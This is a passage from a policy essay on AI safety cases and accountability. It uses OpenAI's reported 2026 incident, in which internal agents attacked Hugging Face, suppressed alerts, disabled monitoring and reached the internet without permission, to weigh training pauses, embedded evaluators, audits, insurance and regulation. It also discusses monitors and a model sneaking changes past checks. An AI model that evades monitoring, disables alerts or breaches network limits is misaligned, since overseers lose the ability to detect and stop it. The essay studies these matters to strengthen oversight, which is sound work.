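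OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. Even if other companies have identified the same problem, that is a limited defence, because courts can find a whole industry's practices careless, as one did with the tugboats that had no radios.

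Boone also reports that Bonta used OpenAI's publications against it. In October the company had disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and about a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer for another developer might reasonably conclude that such findings are safer unpublished, but withholding information is also legally risky, at least once an official has asked for it, because the state attacks OpenAI for that too.

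### The documents that followed

Pressure on OpenAI to publish more details began almost at once. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted OpenAI to share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". The main dates after that show how closely documents and decisions followed each other.

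| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI shuts down the experimental model and pauses training for about two weeks |
| 18 August | It announces that it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework |
| Late August | It publishes its technical report, with a plan of action |
| 20 September | Another agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses the new breach and pauses training again |
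| 28 September | It publishes guidelines on safety cases for training |
| 1 October | It ends the pause |
| 16 November | California sues |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes an overview of how it manages risk |

OpenAI said in August that the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The reasons for the revision were the attack and OpenAI's conclusion that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical level of hacking ability. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

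OpenAI's most convincing change in August was to require new monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. This suggests that OpenAI wanted more than a stronger legal defence, since better documentation alone could have cost much less.

OpenAI says that its expanded monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the company had improved the system using what it learned from this attack, and the system may miss a different one.

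The plan of action also listed, under headings that read "Changes made", several measures that OpenAI was still developing or extending. Britain's offshore regulator had accepted many early safety cases on similar promises. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent got through the network restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Its report described a much smaller breach than the July attack, but the plan had made network isolation its first priority.

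### Did a safety case govern the restart?

OpenAI set conditions for ending the September pause. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, and then have people attack the system to look for other weaknesses. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI also said it would resume only "when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Outsiders could check the first two conditions if OpenAI published the results, but they could not check whether OpenAI was confident.

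OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* three days before the restart. It argued that written safety documents "should be required" before a developer continues training a frontier model by reinforcement learning. Ideally those documents would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in ways that are hard to predict. It was still working on a framework to formalise the practices.

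The guidelines are more demanding than that wording suggests. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team argues that its methods for aligning, containing and monitoring the model are adequate. Another team member then looks for flaws, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine it, such as a new security weakness, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause all affected training immediately.

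OpenAI could have completed all this between 28 September and 1 October if its staff had started earlier, but it described the practices as still being introduced. The word "should" also makes it unclear whether OpenAI required them for this restart. An outsider can work out from the conditions and the guidelines what a well-governed restart would involve, but cannot tell whether OpenAI carried one out.

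The first restart, in August, had even less to support it because it came before the guidelines. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, questioned how quickly the company had resumed after only partial repairs. It argues that such decisions are covered by OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general, under which its nonprofit parent kept control over safety. The campaign sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight it promised. That is a critic's judgement, but the campaign identifies a body with the power to refuse a restart, and most AI safety cases lack one.

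### Applying the six signs

OpenAI's documents from before the attack do badly on the six signs of a safety case that could prevent harm. No argument written for the July tests has emerged, so there was nothing to change the decision to run or restart them. The governance framework records some doubt about how to grade loss of control, but none about whether the test environment was secure. The staff on call seem to have had the authority to stop the test in June, but no stated conditions for doing so are publicly known. OpenAI announced the revision of its main framework only after the attack, although the warnings had started in May. The framework covers monitoring, a precaution that is hard to prove, in a few general phrases.

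If OpenAI followed its September guidelines, its safety cases would show most of the signs of serving prevention. The guidelines call for a safety argument before training begins or continues, a written dissent, people with vetoes, and a pause when the evidence changes. They also cover precautions that a court would struggle to reconstruct, such as how quickly staff must respond to an urgent alert before training stops automatically. The veto is probably the weakest point, because the people who hold it work for a company that wants the training to continue. OpenAI tries to offset this by including safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible. The guidelines are only a procedure, so an outsider needs to see a completed case before crediting them with preventing any harm.

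### Learning from failure or preparing for judgement?

Much of what OpenAI did after July looks like learning. It paused training twice and accepted a large computing cost. OpenAI admits in its technical report that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, and gives the date on which staff let the test continue. A lawyer would have preferred to leave that out. A lawyer would also have preferred to do without the dissent reports and the tamper-proof records of agents' actions that another rule in the guidelines calls for, because an opposing lawyer could ask for all of these in discovery.

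There are also signs that OpenAI was preparing for legal scrutiny. Its outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were working to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that American companies use after a breach to protect findings with legal privilege. The technical report is vaguest about decisions, which a negligence claim would probably focus on. OpenAI also published its demanding new rules as evolving guidelines, and it is not clear that SB 53's penalty for broken promises applies to these.

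The timing of OpenAI's safety documents does little to show whether they were meant for legal defence or to prevent harm. *Managing frontier AI risk* could look like a reply to California's lawsuit because it appeared two days after the state sued. It describes training models offline and halting research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At least some of the work came before the lawsuit, since OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a post on detecting misaligned models on 29 October and one on a tool for stopping AI workloads on 9 November. That earlier work does not prove a purely preventive motive, because the subpoenas had already arrived and a lawsuit was foreseeable from July.

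In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also urges governments to require developers to secure their systems. This is consistent with OpenAI having learned from its failure, but asking for rules that cover every developer also supports its claim that the whole industry shares responsibility for that failure.

After the attack, OpenAI most plausibly pursued both harm prevention and legal defence, with engineers building better monitoring while lawyers controlled what went to the Attorney General. There is little sign that OpenAI was preparing a legal defence before the attack. It was open about writing its governance framework to comply with the law, and its legal department oversees the updates, so routine compliance best explains that document. If Pachocki's account is right, sincere overconfidence explains the missing monitoring better than a legal motive does.

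The most useful internal records for testing this account would be whatever staff wrote between 5 and 7 July about restarting the hacking tests. If they considered other ways out and wrongly dismissed them, they were overconfident. If they discussed keeping the June alert out of writing, the legal motive would look much stronger than it does now. For the October restart, the most useful record would be a dated safety case with its dissent report and the training team's answers, especially if a reviewer had delayed the run.

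Investigators could also compare what OpenAI's engineers knew about the 80 losses of control with what the company gave California. A large difference would be evidence of legal caution, although OpenAI might have withheld some details to avoid teaching others how to attack its systems. Another sign, visible to outsiders without a subpoena, is whether OpenAI moves the veto and the dissent report into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

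## What would tie a safety case to the prevention of harm?

OpenAI's September guidelines call for a written dissent and a veto so that a safety argument can change a decision. Most other proposed remedies have the same aim. AI developers have tried few of them for long, so the evidence on them comes mainly from older industries and a handful of outside reviews.

### A document tied to a decision

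The easiest remedy is to change what the developer has to write. In each safety case, the developer would state which decision it informs, what result would reverse that decision and when the case expires. A separate team would write the argument against the safety case.

If a safety case names the decision it informs, readers can tell whether it came too late. A case dated 15 March, for example, is too late for a decision to let staff use a model from 1 March. If the case also names a result that would reverse the decision, outsiders can check whether it could have changed anything. They can't check this for DeepMind's case or Anthropic's August report. But a developer that chooses the reversing result by itself can choose one it already knows the model won't produce. It can also drop the commitment later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Someone outside the company should therefore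 agree to the choice of result before testing starts.

An expiry date forces the developer to revise the case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want auditors to attach conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when a condition fails. DeepMind's case was valid for a limited time but had no such conditions. A safety case probably needs both a date and conditions, since the date still applies when nobody notices a change. Expiry dates fail if renewal becomes routine and the developer updates the cover page without revising the case.

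The case against is meant to bring out doubts that the main team has missed or played down. The best evidence for it is the outside review of DeepMind's case. But those reviewers noted many of their criticisms on first reading, so one careful reading by an experienced sceptic may provide much of the benefit. A company could weaken the exercise by choosing people whose pay depends on the release. Its lawyers could also ask for objections to be spoken rather than written down, as many lawyers ask of investigators after a data breach.

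### One claim, written two ways

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The table shows how a hypothetical developer might write a similar claim, first for legal defence and then for prevention. The harm threshold in the prevention version is close to the one DeepMind's reviewers had to supply.

| Part | Written for legal defence | Written for prevention |
|---|---|---|
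| Decision | None named | Whether to let 3,000 engineers run the model as an agent from 1 March |
| Claim | "We have found no evidence that the model can cause severe harm when used as intended" | Until 1 June, the model cannot use the company's systems to cause an incident with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Reason | "Our testing is consistent with industry practice" | Every software update goes to 1% of customers first, and the model cannot change that setting |
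| Evidence | "A comprehensive suite of evaluations" | In 300 attempts, the model never got an unapproved change past the company's checks |
| Doubts | "No testing can exclude every risk" | The model may have recognised the tests, and nobody tested several copies working together |
| What would reverse the decision | Nothing named | One successful attempt, or an outside team that manages to change the 1% setting |
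| Expiry | None | 1 June, or earlier if the company retrains the model or gives it new tools |

Every statement in the legal version could be true of a dangerous model. A developer that barely looked can say it found no evidence. The words "as intended" exclude cases where the model is stolen, staff are careless or the model misbehaves. The reference to industry practice is meant for a court.

The prevention version can be wrong, and someone can discover the error before March. For example, an engineer might point out that urgent security fixes skip the 1% stage, and the company could then close that route to harm. The team may even have added the 1% stage because it could not otherwise explain why one bad update would do limited damage. A 1% stage would have limited the CrowdStrike failure to about 85,000 computers.

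A reader can also use the number of attempts to judge how strong the evidence is. If the model succeeded once in every 100 attempts on average, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a success rate that high is unlikely. But if it succeeded once in every 1,000 attempts, it would still have a 74% chance of failing all 300. If engineers gave it 10,000 tasks a day and it tried to slip something through on each, it would succeed about ten times a day. The developer therefore needs the 1% stage as well as the tests.

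The more useful version is also riskier in court. If several copies of the model worked together to cause an accident, an opposing lawyer would read the recorded doubt to the jury. The company could reduce that risk by testing several copies together before March. A developer that has to satisfy only its lawyers will still tend to choose the vaguer version, so the choice depends largely on who else it has to satisfy.

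### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. That is right, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

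Evaluators who work inside a company can watch those procedures. This mainly helps with precautions that are hard to prove, and it lets evaluators raise a problem before a decision is made. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its arrangement with METR, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, announces four assessors. The table also draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

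| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research (six people for four months), Transluce (six weeks), METR and Goodfire |
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A set scope for each assessor; in Transluce's case, OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
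| Power to stop a model | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says the access it has is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

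Internal messages could be especially useful, for example to show why OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July. An assessor who can see only test results would miss these messages.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A formal confirmation could become evidence in court, so OpenAI's lawyers will probably want to check each one.

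Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety case documentation. It will publicly report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, and it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This last term may be the most useful in either company's arrangements, because a board committee is closer than any outside evaluator to being able to reject a safety case. The public will learn less, because Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models like the experimental one that attacked Hugging Face.

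Outside reviewers have already corrected safety arguments. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that the August report would have told readers more about the pace of research if it had said "roughly two" instead of "less than two". Neither correction is known to have changed a decision about a model. Transluce's work only begins in December, so nobody can yet say whether evaluators inside a company prevent harm.

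Redactions can hide most of what evaluators learn. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that it had noted any redaction important to its conclusions. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the key evidence on research speed. Anthropic could redact any non-public information for that assessment, a wider right than it described in October, so the narrower terms may not have applied. METR could still tell readers how far its findings depended on hidden evidence. Every evaluator should have that right, because it burdens the developer very little and lets evaluators warn readers which conclusions they cannot check.

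Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

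The objection about power seems stronger than the one about friendship, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's arguments. But outsiders could not tell if METR had softened other criticism to protect its access. Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would answer part of Gyges's objection.

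### Who pays the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues want to turn such reviews into regular audits. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety claims and examine how the company makes decisions as well as how its models behave. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the next, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, relies less on what the company says. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even in a good audit, auditors would have to take some of the company's statements on trust.

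An auditor paid by the company it examines also has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer pays $5 million a year and would replace its auditor after a critical report. That report would cost the auditor $25 million in fees over five years. If a lenient report had a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to outweigh the lost fees. Few auditors could pay that much. The problem is worse in frontier AI than in ordinary accounting because an auditor that loses a client has few others to replace it.

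Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One would be a levy on all developers, with a public body choosing each auditor. An auditor would then no longer lose a client by writing a critical report. Under Illinois's audit law, the developer still chooses its auditor.

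OpenAI's arrangements with Transluce and Goodfire differ in how independent they are. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it is harder to count as an outside check than Transluce's.

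Many contributors to the auditing proposal work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies. They know the problems well, and they would get more work if governments or insurers required audits.

### A public power to refuse

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models only because developers cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, or action when officials and the company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants the government to close ten gaps, four of which bear directly on safety cases:

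- Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before a release.
- Nobody independently verifies their safety claims.
- The government lacks the power to restrict or halt deployment.
- The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.

Closing the first three gaps would create something close to Britain's offshore oil system, which provides the best evidence that safety cases can reduce danger when their reader has the power to refuse them. Each measure is weaker alone. Without that power, officials can end up filing the evidence without acting on it. Officials who can halt a model but never see evidence beforehand may act only after an accident.

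The committee also thinks Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. A developer with perfect paperwork could comply with California's law and still breach such a duty. But if courts accepted thorough documentation as proof that a developer had done enough, developers would again have an incentive to buy paperwork.

British law also has limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Britain might block domestic sales of an American model, but it would struggle to stop a dangerous training run in California and could not recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The regulator would also need people who can challenge a developer's argument, and the committee warns that government must assemble the right skills.

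*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that those organisations are often less able to identify risks. In the earlier worked example, containment would have saved the developer nothing if its customers had agreed to cover all its liability. The committee says responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For a flaw in the model itself, that will usually be the developer.

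### An insurer owned by the developers

A court may take years to reach a verdict, and most cases settle before anyone investigates the cause properly. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) therefore proposes a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies it covers. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research.

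A common fund is attractive because each company would have its own money at risk in its rivals' accidents. Suppose five members contribute equally to a fund that pays for all harm, whether or not anyone was negligent. In the worked example, containment costs one developer $10 million a year and reduces expected harm by $50 million. The developer's share of that saving is only $10 million, so it gains nothing overall. The other four members save a total of $40 million, so they have a strong reason to insist on containment.

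The insurer could demand a safety case before covering a model, and refuse cover if the argument failed. It could also require a revision after an incident at any member company. Both requirements would put pressure on developers before an accident, provided they could not operate without cover. But like any insurer, it would need to be able to inspect the containment measures.

Competition could also undermine the mutual. Members may refuse to show rivals their training methods, or agree on lenient standards because they all want to release models. A fund large enough for a $5 billion accident might be far too small for a catastrophe. There is no record of such an insurer for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues list two of its three proposers as working for the AI Underwriting Company, so those two may have a commercial interest in recommending insurance.

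### Protection for candour, penalties for falsehood

Even a developer with demanding readers may leave out a doubt that could hurt it in court. In an earlier variation on the worked example, writing down a weakness raised the chance of a negligence finding from 60% to 80%. A developer that did not intend to repair the weakness would therefore save $20 million a year in expected liability (2% × 20% × $5 billion) by not writing it down. If investigators would discover the omission one time in five, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million, 100 times California's maximum for one violation, to cancel that saving.

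Legal protection would give the developer a financial reason to record its doubts and act on them. If a court could not count the written hazard analysis against the developer, recording the weakness and making the repairs would cut expected liability from $60 million to $45 million (1.5% × 60% × $5 billion). Without that protection, the same steps would save nothing.

Evidence from aviation and breach lawyers gives little support for protecting a company's own records, so any protection for a developer should be narrow. The protection could cover the analysis but leave test results and other facts available to victims, because otherwise a company could hide any awkward fact by putting it in the protected file. It could also lapse if the developer lied, withheld a known hazard from its auditor or did nothing about the danger.

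Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is held responsible for the harm.

### Immunity for filing a document

Illinois's failed bill SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability if they published the right documents, followed them and were not reckless. Such a shield would undo most of the other remedies, even if legislators adopted them all.

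If a developer were immune from liability unless it acted recklessly, it would have no legal reason to name a result that could delay its release. It would also have a reason to keep out the separate team and the outside evaluators, because a written warning that it ignored could prove recklessness and end its immunity. The mutual insurer would have few claims to pay, so its members would gain little from inspecting each other. Legal protection for candid analysis would add little to the immunity the developer already had. Penalties for false statements would remain, but a developer could avoid them by making its claims vague.

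Only a regulator's power to refuse a release would remain fully effective, because that power does not depend on liability. Neither Britain nor California has given a regulator that power over frontier AI.
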